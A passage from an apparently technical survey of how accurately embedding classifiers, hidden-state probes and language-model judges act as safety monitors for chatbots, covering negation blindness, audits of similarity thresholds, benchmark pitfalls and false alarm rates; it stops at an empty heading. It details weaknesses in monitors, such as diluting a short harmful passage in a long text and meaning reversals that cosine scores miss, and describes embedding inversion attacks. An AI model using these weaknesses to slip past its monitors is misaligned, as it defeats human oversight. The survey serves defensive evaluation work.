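Losing information in an embedding increases a classifier's Bayes error only if that information helps predict the label. Suppose four sentences are equally likely, with A and B problematic and C and D acceptable. If each has its own vector, the Bayes error is zero. If the encoder gives B and C the same vector, a classifier has to treat them alike, so it gets one of them wrong and the Bayes error rises to 25%. If the encoder had merged A and B instead, the error would have stayed at zero, because they have the same label.

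When problems are rare, missing them adds little to the overall error rate. If C were 999 times as common as B and both kinds of error counted equally, the best classifier would accept the vector that B and C share and miss B every time.

### Recovering the text from the vector

Real encoders seldom give two texts exactly the same vector. A vector of 384 coordinates, stored as 32-bit numbers, has 12,288 bits. A window of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 needs at most about 3,300, so the vector has more than enough bits to distinguish every such window. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) points out that pooling means the mapping from text to vector is not one-to-one. In principle, many sets of token vectors have the same average, but two ordinary texts would have exactly the same average only by coincidence. However, an encoder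 discards text beyond its maximum input length, so two replies that differ only there get identical vectors.

The best evidence that vectors keep most of a short text comes from attempts to reconstruct it. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered only an approximate, unordered set of words. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues used one model to guess the text from its embedding. They then embedded the guess, and a second model revised it using the embeddings of the guess and the original text. After repeated corrections, this method recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word and 89% of the full names in a set of clinical notes.

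This puts a limit on how much the encoder can have lost. Imagine a classifier that reconstructs the text and then applies the best rule for texts. It can do worse than that rule only when the reconstruction fails. If the method recovers a share $r$ of the texts exactly, then

$$E^*_{\text{embedding}} \le E^*_{\text{text}} + (1-r)$$

With $r=0.92$, encoding raises the Bayes error by at most 8 percentage points. This bound applies only to texts like those in the experiment, which were less than a sixth as long as a 200-token window. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) also notes that the 92% came from the strongest setting reported.

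Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which trains a text generator on public data and then learns a linear map from the target encoder's vectors to its own. Zero2Text needs no training because it uses a pretrained language model to propose candidate sentences. Every attack the paper reviews still requires either access to the encoder or a set of texts with their embeddings.

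Operators have no need to reconstruct replies from their embeddings, since the monitor already has the text. The experiments show that the information is usually in the vector, but reconstruction takes large networks and repeated calls to the encoder. Logistic regression is much weaker than these methods.

A monitor can therefore miss a distinction for three reasons. The vector may not contain it. The vector may contain it in a form that a simple classifier cannot learn from the available examples. Or a trained classifier could detect the distinction, but the monitor relies on cosine similarity, which the distinction barely affects. If a classifier succeeds on new texts, the vector must contain the distinction, but failure does not prove that it is missing.

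### What cosine similarity ignores

Cosine similarity weights agreement in every coordinate equally, so a small but decisive difference can barely change the total. Suppose two embeddings of length 1 agree everywhere except in one coordinate, which is 0.14 for "administer the drug" and −0.14 for "withhold the drug". Their cosine similarity is $1-2(0.14)^2 = 0.961$, about what Frias measured for his pair of study-drug instructions. A logistic regression with a weight of 50 on that coordinate and zero elsewhere would give the two sentences probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001.

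Real encoders show the same pattern. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in the words "very well". Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. This is a single pair, but it shows that cosine similarity need not fall when the meaning reverses.

The word "not" does affect the embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied the text encoders of systems that match captions to images. Putting "not" before a concept changed the embedding by 31% of its length, and the changes for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. The paper concludes that the encoder represents negation and that the failure lies in how similarity scores use it.

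Hidden states behave in much the same way. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) compares ways of identifying which of 30 personas a dialogue model was using from its hidden states. Logistic regression reached AUCs of 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80 on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Cosine similarity on the same hidden states gave AUCs about 0.2 lower for each model. Restricting the cosine comparison to 10 directions in the 4,096-dimensional space, chosen using the labels, recovered more than half of the difference.

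In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) embedded each sentence in three ways, using the average of its token vectors, a special marker token and a random token. How close these embeddings were to one another did not predict how well they performed on linguistic tasks. Nastase and Merlo conclude that the linguistic information is in weighted combinations of coordinates, which a trained classifier learns to detect.

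### Negation, role reversal and hedging

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 encoders on sentences with controlled changes of meaning. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters the graph by a fixed rule and generates a new sentence from it. The program keeps the pair only if a separate model is more than 90% confident that the new sentence contradicts the old one. Two people reviewed 200 of the results and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them.

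Each test compares the original sentence with a true paraphrase and with an altered sentence. The encoder fails if it places the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase. The examples below are invented and use "The old dog chased the cat" as the original.

| Change | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The young dog chased the cat | 30.96% |
| Negation | The old dog did not chase the cat | 29.17% |
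| Role swap | The cat chased the old dog | 20.84% |
| Detail removed | The old dog gave chase | 10.33% |
| More general word | The old animal chased the cat | 8.69% |

Encoders pass most of these tests and do better on role swaps than on negation, but their results depend heavily on how the paraphrases are worded. The paraphrases in one of the two source datasets reuse most of the original's words, while those in the other reuse far fewer. The encoder LaBSE had a combined score of 0.97 on the first dataset and 0.54 on the second, and the best encoder overall fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The datasets differ in other ways too, but we would expect this drop if cosine similarity mostly measures shared words.

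Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tried to recover the missing distinction without changing the encoder. Cao gave more weight to the coordinates that had helped to tell paraphrases from negations, then recomputed the cosine. In the hardest test, the encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations and antonyms, so guessing gives 33%. With 200 training examples, the average accuracy of eight general-purpose encoders rose from 59.2% to 73.7%. Since the encoders were unchanged, the extra correct answers must have come from information already in the vectors.

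With 1,000 examples, the accuracy was only 75.2%. The method uses one weight per coordinate and cannot combine coordinates, so the remaining errors are not necessarily due to missing information. Weights learned from simple negations improved the score on the harder test by just 2.4 points, which suggests that a developer needs training examples of the kind of negation that will appear in the monitored output.

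Another option is to retrain the encoder. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. A hedged version expresses uncertainty, as in "I will probably go to school". They then trained the MPNet encoder to place hedged versions near the original sentence and negated versions far from it.

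One of their benchmarks, NevIR, has pairs of queries that differ in a negation, with one correct document for each. An encoder gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. MPNet scored 8.1%, worse than guessing, because an encoder that places the two queries close together tends to rank the same document first for both, which is always wrong for one of them. Retraining raised the score to 40.6%. Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters that processed the query and both documents together, scored 74.0% without extra training, so the text contained much of the information that the encoders failed to use.

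The retrained encoder's score fell from 43.1 to 35.8 on ordinary search but rose from 65.1 to 69.7 on classification, which may be a good tradeoff for a monitor.

The results for hedging are less clear. Before retraining, "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to the claim that it is a hoax and 0.78 to the claim that there is no doubt about it. Afterwards the figures were 0.39 and 0.85. But Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks do not explicitly measure hedging, and their training treats a hedged sentence as a match for the original. A monitor that has to distinguish "this cures cancer" from "this might cure cancer" needs an encoder that gives the two sentences different embeddings.

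### An audit that separates wording from meaning

It is unclear from the tests so far whether encoders miss reversals of meaning or whether the tests fail to separate meaning from shared words. Frias designed his audit to distinguish between these two explanations. It examines similarity thresholds in agent systems, in which language models carry out tasks with software tools.

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing nearly all of them. Frias measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In his material, ordinary reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. A score based only on wording would therefore rank the reversals as more similar to the original.

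He built a set of test pairs in which meaning and overlap vary independently. This invented example uses the instruction "Delete the backup after the upload finishes":

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Delete the backup once the upload finishes | When copying is complete, remove the spare files |
| Opposite decision | Keep the backup after the upload finishes | When copying is complete, hold on to the spare files |

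Frias ran 80 pairs through nine encoder configurations, using ten original texts for each of two tasks and one pair in every cell. To check the design, he confirmed that cosine similarity could distinguish pairs with many shared words from pairs with few, with an AUC of at least 0.975 every time.

An ordinary test set compares only the bottom-left cell with the top-right one. When Frias made only this comparison, the AUC for telling agreement from reversal was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 0.04 in the others. Taken alone, this backwards ranking would suggest that embeddings are worse than chance at detecting negation.

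Among pairs with similar word overlap, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 depending on the encoder. For reversals and paraphrases that both shared most of their words with the original, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. In the mismatched comparison, a reversal had moved the embedding less than a restatement in all 180 cases. With overlap held constant, it moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias therefore considers the belief that embeddings cannot represent negation to be partly a measurement artefact. The explanation is only partial, since some encoders remained at chance even when overlap was matched.

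The deployed thresholds remain a problem despite the artefact, because real users also write short reversals and long restatements. The production system that Frias audited flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning and none of 15 faithful rewrites. The lowest similarity among the changed instructions was 0.83, far above the alarm threshold of 0.60. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, gave a balanced accuracy below 58%.

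Weakening "must" to "should" and changing a quantity were both harder to detect than negation. The AUC was about 0.44 for negation. On the two test sets, it was 0 and 0.125 for weakening "must" to "should", and 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities. Testing a monitor only on negation would miss these failures, which matter just as much in a dosage or a safety rule.

No single threshold worked well. For a typical encoder, the best thresholds for pairs with many shared words and pairs with few differed by 0.26. Across nine configurations, five thresholds used in practice and two tasks, balanced accuracy never exceeded 70%, and its median was 52.5%.

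Frias also tried three repairs. Switching to the encoder that had done best in the audit left the system at chance. A logistic regression on the similarity and the word overlap scored 0.75 on one set of rewrites but 0.53 on another set written separately. A language-inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, likewise dropped from 0.83 to 0.53, so a team that tested only on its own examples would have accepted either of these last two repairs.

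A single annotator labelled the pairs, and a single language model generated the texts. There are so few pairs that most of the individual confidence intervals include chance. Frias withdrew two of his main claims after finding that they compared reversals and restatements with different amounts of overlap. He tested scores between pairs of texts, so the results do not show how well a classifier trained on labelled embeddings would have done.

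### Safe and unsafe prompts with similar words

An older study, *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024), applied the same kind of comparison to safety. It paired 250 safe prompts with similar unsafe ones and measured the similarity of each pair under 11 encoders. The average similarity between random prompts ranged from 0.09 to 0.72 depending on the encoder, so the study rescaled the scores, with 0 meaning as similar as two random prompts and 1 meaning identical.

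The average similarity was lowest, at 0.36, for figurative language, where a violent word has a harmless meaning. It was 0.59 for pairs that differed in context, such as a question about stealing a car and one about stealing a car in a video game. It was highest, at 0.64, for questions about history. Most encoders could barely separate a request for the reasons behind Hitler's attack on Poland from a request to justify it.

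Kim and colleagues interpret high similarity as a lack of safety knowledge, but they did not hold word overlap constant or train a classifier. A classifier may still be able to separate pairs with high cosine similarity, like the two drug instructions above. The study also covers only short English prompts.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours of each of 939 unsafe prompts belonged to the same category of harm as the prompt. Requests for private information and prompts expressing stereotypes clustered well, while disinformation and hate speech were scattered among other topics. A classifier can learn a tight cluster from a few examples, but it needs examples from each part of a scattered category.

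### What a simple classifier cannot find

Even when the vector contains everything needed, a flat boundary may be unable to use it. Consider four replies to someone asking about household safety: "mix bleach with ammonia", "do not mix bleach with ammonia", "call a doctor" and "do not call a doctor". The first and last are dangerous. Suppose negation adds the same vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to every sentence, and write $s$ for the linear score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}+b$. Then

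$$s(\text{mix}) + s(\text{not call}) = s(\text{not mix}) + s(\text{call})$$

because each side contains $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ exactly once. A correct classifier would need both scores on the left to be above the threshold and both on the right to be below it, which is impossible. All four vectors are different, so the Bayes error is zero, but logistic regression gets at most three of the four right.

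Real encoders are less regular than this. *Similarity Is Not Logic* reports an average cosine of 0.62 between the shifts, so negation moves different concepts in somewhat different directions. A flat boundary may therefore separate some cases that it could not if the shifts were identical. A more flexible classifier could handle identical shifts too, but it would have to learn from examples which actions are dangerous to recommend and which are dangerous to advise against.

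A classifier can also fit a small training set perfectly without finding a real distinction. In a space of 384 coordinates, a flat boundary can separate any 385 vectors, however they are labelled, unless they all lie in one hyperplane. A developer with 300 labelled texts could therefore reach 100% accuracy on them even if the labels were random. To tell whether the classifier has found a real distinction, the developer needs to measure its accuracy on new texts.

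*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether a sentence's embedding reveals which propositions the sentence contains, which a monitor would need to know to check a reply against a source. Cosine similarity was between 0.68 and 0.71 both for propositions that belonged to the sentence and for those that did not. The paper also tried to rebuild the sentence's embedding as a weighted sum of its propositions' embeddings, which left 94% to 99.99% of it unexplained. A language-inference model could tell from the text whether a sentence contained a proposition. The negative result for embeddings is hard to interpret because the tests rule out one simple arrangement of the information, but not a classifier trained on the embeddings of both texts.

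### Does the number of dimensions limit a monitor?

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about search systems that embed queries and documents and rank the documents by the dot product of the vectors. A table $A$ has one row per query and one column per document, with a 1 where the document is relevant to the query and a 0 elsewhere. The theorem concerns how many dimensions the vectors need for every query's relevant documents to rank first.

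The answer depends on the sign rank. Replace each 0 in the table with −1, which gives the matrix $2A-1$. Its sign rank is the smallest rank of any matrix of real numbers whose entries have the same signs. Weller and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient dimension $d_{\min}$ satisfies

$$\text{rank}_{\pm}(2A-1) - 1 \;\le\; d_{\min} \;\le\; \text{rank}_{\pm}(2A-1)$$

Some tables have arbitrarily high sign rank, so for any fixed number of dimensions there are patterns of relevance that no encoder can represent, however well it is trained.

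To find where the limit lies in practice, Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without any text. They made every possible pair of documents the correct answer to some query, then added documents until the optimisation failed. Extrapolating from vectors with a few dozen dimensions, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions could handle about 4 million documents and 3,072 dimensions about 107 million.

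The LIMIT test uses short descriptions of what people like, with queries such as "who likes quokkas?". In a version with only 46 documents, the best encoder placed fewer than 60% of the correct answers in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all the text at once, answered all 1,000 queries correctly. The theorem alone cannot explain the encoders' failure, because directly optimised vectors solve the small version with 12 dimensions and the encoders had at least 1,024. How the encoders arrange the texts must be a large part of the problem.

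A monitor that makes one yes-or-no decision is a much easier case. Its weight vector is the only query, so the table has one row. A matrix with one row has a sign rank of 1, so the lower bound on the dimension is $1-1=0$, which rules out no embedding size. An encoder could even place all problematic texts at +1 and all acceptable ones at −1 on a single line. Because the sign rank cannot exceed the number of rows, the six harm categories of LionGuard 2 would need at most six dimensions, and its encoder has 3,072.

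That does not guarantee that a given monitor will work. The theorem assumes that the developer can choose vectors to suit the task, but the developer of an embedding classifier usually has to use the vectors that someone else's encoder produces. The bleach example involves only one decision, but the four vectors lie where no flat boundary can separate them correctly.

The theorem is more relevant to a monitor that compares each text with a library of known harmful texts, as Kim and colleagues describe for prompts. Such a monitor performs a search, and it may need to represent more patterns of matches as the library grows. Weller and colleagues did not study how the limit changes when a system is allowed to make some mistakes, so the theorem gives no error rate for such a monitor.

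## How accurate trained embedding classifiers are on complete texts

On public safety benchmarks, trained embedding classifiers label roughly 75% to 90% of complete texts correctly. Problematic texts are far more common in these benchmarks than in ordinary chatbot traffic, and most of the tests use prompts rather than replies. Whether a small classifier matches a larger model depends largely on the test texts and on how many false alarms an operator can accept.

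### A fine-tuned Sentence-BERT guardrail

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, by Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, describes an embedding classifier with 67 million parameters. Its encoder is DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, fine-tuned on labelled texts in groups of three. Each group has an anchor text $A$, a text $P$ with the same label and a text $N$ with a different label. If $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, the basic form of the training loss is

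$$\max\big(0,\; d(A,P) - d(A,N) + 1\big)$$

The loss is zero once $N$ is at least 1 farther from the anchor than $P$, so training pulls texts with the same label together. A small neural network then classifies the averaged 768-dimensional embedding.

Zheng and colleagues trained the guardrail on 8,637 texts and tested it on 1,037, all from AEGIS, a set of English conversations with language models that NVIDIA published with human safety labels. They designed the guardrail mainly for user prompts. The best version classified 88.8% of the test texts correctly. In an earlier comparison, training on separate categories of harm instead of a single "unsafe" label raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.1%, a difference of only seven texts.

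They compare the guardrail with larger models using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are right) with the detection rate $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The guardrail scored 0.89, the same as the published scores of the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard and a 43-billion-parameter safety model from NVIDIA. The original Llama Guard scored 0.62. However, Zheng and colleagues quoted the other models' scores instead of rerunning the models. They also removed ambiguous texts, which the AEGIS evaluation counts as unsafe, and this probably made their test easier. For their best configuration, they held back no training data for validation, so they may have chosen it by its test score.

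An F1 score also looks high when most texts are unsafe. In this test set, 636 of the 1,037 texts are unsafe, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.76. The guardrail made about 116 errors. If it misjudged safe and unsafe texts at the same rate, its false alarm rate would be about 11%.

Zheng and colleagues treat safety as topic classification. They avoid encoders trained to detect contradictions, because two contradictory statements usually share a topic. That choice suits categories such as weapons or drugs, but it makes the classifier less sensitive to negation, and a monitor needs that sensitivity to tell a warning from an instruction.

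### Classifying by prediction error

Averaging the token vectors discards their order. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) keeps the order and classifies a reply, with or without its prompt, by whether the sequence of vectors develops more like that of a safe text or an unsafe one.

An encoder first turns the reply into one vector per token, $\mathbf{y}_1,\dots,\mathbf{y}_L$. The method appends extra features calculated from each vector, giving a longer vector $\mathbf{z}_k$, so that a linear rule can capture some nonlinear patterns. It then takes the replies labelled safe and finds, by least squares, the matrix $\mathbf{A}_s$ that best predicts each vector from the one before:

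$$\mathbf{z}_{k+1} \approx \mathbf{A}_s\,\mathbf{z}_k$$

The replies labelled unsafe give a second matrix, $\mathbf{A}_u$. For a new reply, both matrices predict every next token vector. Let $\epsilon_{s,k}$ and $\epsilon_{u,k}$ be the distances between their predictions and the actual $\mathbf{y}_{k+1}$. The score is

$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_k \epsilon_{u,k}^2\Big)^{1/2} - \Big(\sum_k \epsilon_{s,k}^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

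If the unsafe matrix has errors of 3 and 4 on a short reply and the safe matrix has errors of 6 and 8, the score is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}-\sqrt{6^2+8^2}=5-10=-5$. The negative score means that the reply develops more like the unsafe examples. The monitor flags the reply if the score is below the threshold. One sentence in the paper reverses the signs, but the paper's decision rule is the one described here. To include the prompt, the method fits two more matrices, one to safe prompts and one to unsafe prompts, and adds their squared errors under the same square roots.

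The method fits its matrices to labelled texts, so it is a trained classifier, although Akrout and colleagues say that it needs no task-specific training. With 4,096 coordinates per token, each matrix has at least 16.8 million entries, which makes the classifier much larger than logistic regression.

The three encoders tested were Qwen3-Embed with 0.6 billion parameters, Mistral with 7.2 billion and Llama-3 with 8 billion. The two main test sets, each with 12,000 examples, came from a later version of AEGIS and from BeaverTails, a collection of human prompts with model replies. On AEGIS, Qwen3-Embed scored slightly higher than Llama-3 when given only the replies, with an F1 of 72.9% against 72.1%. When the prompts were added, Llama-3 scored higher, at 73.8% against 71.9%. On BeaverTails, Qwen3-Embed stayed ahead with the prompts included, at 80.0% against 78.7%.

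Akrout and colleagues argue that harm in AEGIS depends more on how the reply relates to the prompt, and that Llama-3 captures this because it processes text strictly from left to right. This explanation is doubtful because they also list Qwen3-Embed as a decoder-only model, and such models normally process text in the same direction. The score also adds the prompt's errors to the reply's, so unless the encoder reads the two together, a harmless-looking prompt followed by a harmless-looking reply will still look safe.

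They also report that longer replies are easier to classify. F1, detection rate and accuracy together determine the false alarm rate and the share of unsafe texts, and these two figures make the results look less favourable. The table gives both for Qwen3-Embed on BeaverTails with the prompts included.

| | All replies | At least 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Detection rate | 78.3% | 89.5% |
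| Share of texts that are unsafe (calculated) | 55% | 68% |
| False alarm rate (calculated) | 21% | 36% |
| Balanced accuracy (calculated) | 78% | 77% |

The longer replies have a higher F1 because more of them are unsafe and the monitor flags a larger share of both safe and unsafe replies. It separates the two classes about as well as it does on shorter replies. The F1 of 86.7% is close to the 87.3% that BeaverTails reports for its own moderation model, but flagging every long reply would already give about 81%.

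### Embeddings compared with hidden states

A hidden-state probe could have an advantage over an embedding classifier because it uses vectors from a large model that has to represent the prompt's meaning to answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports this idea with Latent Guard, which checks whether a prompt's hidden states are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. Latent Guard identified 93.9% of the harmful prompts that a Llama 2 model did not refuse, compared with 45.5% for Llama Guard 3.

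Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but... Do LLMs Understand the Safety*, trained a small neural network on Mistral-7B's hidden state at the last prompt token. This network detected 87% of unsafe prompts in the test set of WildJailbreak, which includes many disguised requests. Llama Guard detected 56%, and Mistral itself detected 84% when asked to classify the prompts. A larger network that read every token's hidden state detected 95%, but it also flagged 15% of the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU-Redux, compared with 1% for the small network.

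The probe was trained on other examples from WildJailbreak, which gave it an advantage over Llama Guard. Exam questions are also an easy test of false alarms, because they look nothing like harmful requests. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) likewise reports an AUC of 0.98 for a network trained and tested on WildJailbreak, using the hidden states of Llama 3.1-8B. None of these three comparisons included a sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same examples, so they cannot show that hidden states are the better input.

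*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares classifiers trained on embeddings from the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 with classifiers trained on the hidden states of 15 language models. The researchers trained logistic regression and a small neural network on each type of input, using the same labelled prompts. They also trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count words and word pairs and give more weight to the rarer ones.

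Mishra and colleagues' result depended on where they read the hidden states. At the last token of the user's instruction, the probes did about as well as the embedding classifiers, and the original Latent Guard ranked prompts less accurately than the word counts in all 15 models. Detection was better at the last position before the reply begins, where the hidden states may already reflect whether the model will refuse. To measure it, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At that threshold, the monitor caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%.

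Much of this gain came from the model's own refusals. Some of the extra detections were refusals in unusual words, which an automatic search for standard refusal phrases had counted as answers. This position therefore adds little for an operator who wants an independent check on the model. The study used one sentence encoder and only prompts, many of them reworded to differ from the training data, so a newer encoder or a test on replies could change the comparison.

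### Cheap monitors in production

The strongest results for monitors that need little compute come from companies that can read the hidden states of their own models. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. Their paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compares linear probes with separate language models fine-tuned for the same task. The best probes performed at a level between that of a separate model needing about 2% of the compute used to run the main model and that of one needing about 9%. Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked as well as using a separate model that needed 25% of the main model's compute.

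A probe that averaged hidden states over the whole prompt performed worse than the smallest separate model, but used only 0.6% of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains 20 dangerous tokens, each with a linear score of 4, and the rest score −4. The average is −3.84, which logistic regression turns into a probability of 0.021, compared with 0.018 for a completely harmless prompt.

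Their better probe converts each token's score into a probability $s_t$ and keeps a running average:

$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$$

The final score is the highest value of $m_t$, which is 0.98 in this example. Kramár and colleagues found a similar weakness in averaged probes on long prompts about cyberattacks. Sentence encoders usually average token vectors too, so an embedding classifier may have the same problem when it processes a long text in one piece. Splitting the text into shorter windows would reduce the dilution, but it gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

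Kramár and colleagues' best probes, which were designed to handle long prompts, performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as judges and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* covers whole exchanges, including the reply. Anthropic's researchers trained a linear probe on every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At a refusal rate of 0.1% on ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It outperformed the smaller of two fine-tuned language models and nearly matched the larger, which was built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, and the average over ordinary conversations largely hides these errors.

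The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Anthropic's production system screens every exchange with the probe, sends suspicious ones to the larger classifier, and combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The false alarm rate was therefore at most about 0.05%, and presumably lower because some of the flagged exchanges would have been real attacks.

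Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts against the system and found one serious vulnerability. An earlier system without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts. The new system's rate is lower, but with only one event the difference could easily be due to chance. The new system also needed about an eighth as much computation as the earlier one, which is a clearer improvement.

### Language models as judges

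An operator without access to hidden states can instead ask a general language model whether a text is harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared this approach with five monitoring products on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. GPT-4 detected about 87% of the harmful prompts in both forms, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, detected 80% and 55% of the disguised harmful prompts but only 0.2% and 5% of the plain ones. (The paper's summary table lists these figures the other way round, but its results for each type of harm show that the two columns are swapped.)

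Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general capability matters more than specialised training, but the products they chose to test limit that conclusion. Some of the products appear to check mainly for the form of a known attack, and one of the best, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor to this benchmark, reached a different result for ordinary content moderation. It tested 33 systems and included replies as well as prompts. The table shows three of the leading systems on replies.

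| System | Type | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General model | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 |

The differences in detection are not statistically significant, so a specialised system can match a much larger general one on this test and respond sooner. But Qwen3Guard is a language model with 8 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence of how well a classifier with a few hundred weights would perform. The test also excluded borderline cases and used only synthetic replies.

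General models did better than specialised systems on disguised prompts, many of which were harmless requests written in the style of an attack. The median false alarm rate on these harmless requests was 50.4% for specialised systems and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, detected 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Two specialised detectors beat every general model at detecting prompt injection, in which a text contains hidden instructions for the model.

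Waibl and colleagues also found that a monitor can score higher by recognising the source of the test prompts. In their first run, Ministral detected about 97% of harmful prompts, far more than the other systems, but a related Mistral model had generated the synthetic ones. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. An embedding classifier could learn the same shortcut if one language model writes most of its harmful training examples and people write the harmless ones.

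### Detection at low false alarm rates

A monitor with a good average score can be almost useless at the false alarm rate a service needs. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) showed this on ToxicChat, a test set of 4,721 harmless and 362 toxic prompts. The paper's own monitor, MULI, is a logistic regression on the scores Llama 2 assigns to each possible first token of its reply.

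| Monitor | Best accuracy | Detection at 10% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 97.7% | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% |
| Llama Guard | 95.5% | 90.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 94.9% | 86.2% | 39.0% | 6.1% |

Llama Guard is only about two percentage points less accurate than MULI, but at a false alarm rate of 0.1% it catches one eighth as many toxic prompts. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because most of the prompts are harmless, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 92.9% accurate.

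These figures are specific to one set of prompts. On prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, the OpenAI system detected 63.7% at the same false alarm rate. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to LMSYS-Chat-1M having fewer ambiguous prompts. In ToxicChat, a rate of 0.1% allows fewer than five false alarms, so a few mislabelled harmless prompts could change the result considerably.

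AUC can hide the same failure. If scores are normally distributed as in the earlier worked example, but those of problematic texts can have any mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the AUC is $\Phi\big(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each row of the next table has an AUC of 0.98.

| Spread of problematic scores, $\sigma$ | Mean of problematic scores, $\mu$ | Detection at 0.1% false alarms |
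|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 6% |
| 1 | 2.90 | 43% |
| 2 | 4.59 | 77% |

False alarm rates from 0 to 1% cover a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so performance there can change the AUC by at most 0.01. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measured the area with false alarm rates plotted on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the interval from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the interval from 1% to 10%.

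Averaging over several sets of harmless texts can also hide a higher rate of false alarms on the texts most like real chatbot use. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a classifier of hidden states flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven sets. It flagged none of the code or school mathematics problems. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions that is closer to what people ask a chatbot, it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%, depending on the language model.

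Test sets are often too small to establish a low false alarm rate. If a monitor raises no alarm on $n$ harmless texts, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about $3/n$. *BELLS-O* has 300 harmless texts, so a measured rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. Repeating the evaluation five times on the same texts, as Waibl and colleagues did, doesn't change this limit. An operator would need about 3,000 harmless texts without an alarm to support a claim of 0.1%. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial safety service, cautiously calculates precision from the upper end of the confidence interval where there were no false alarms.

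### When a small classifier is enough

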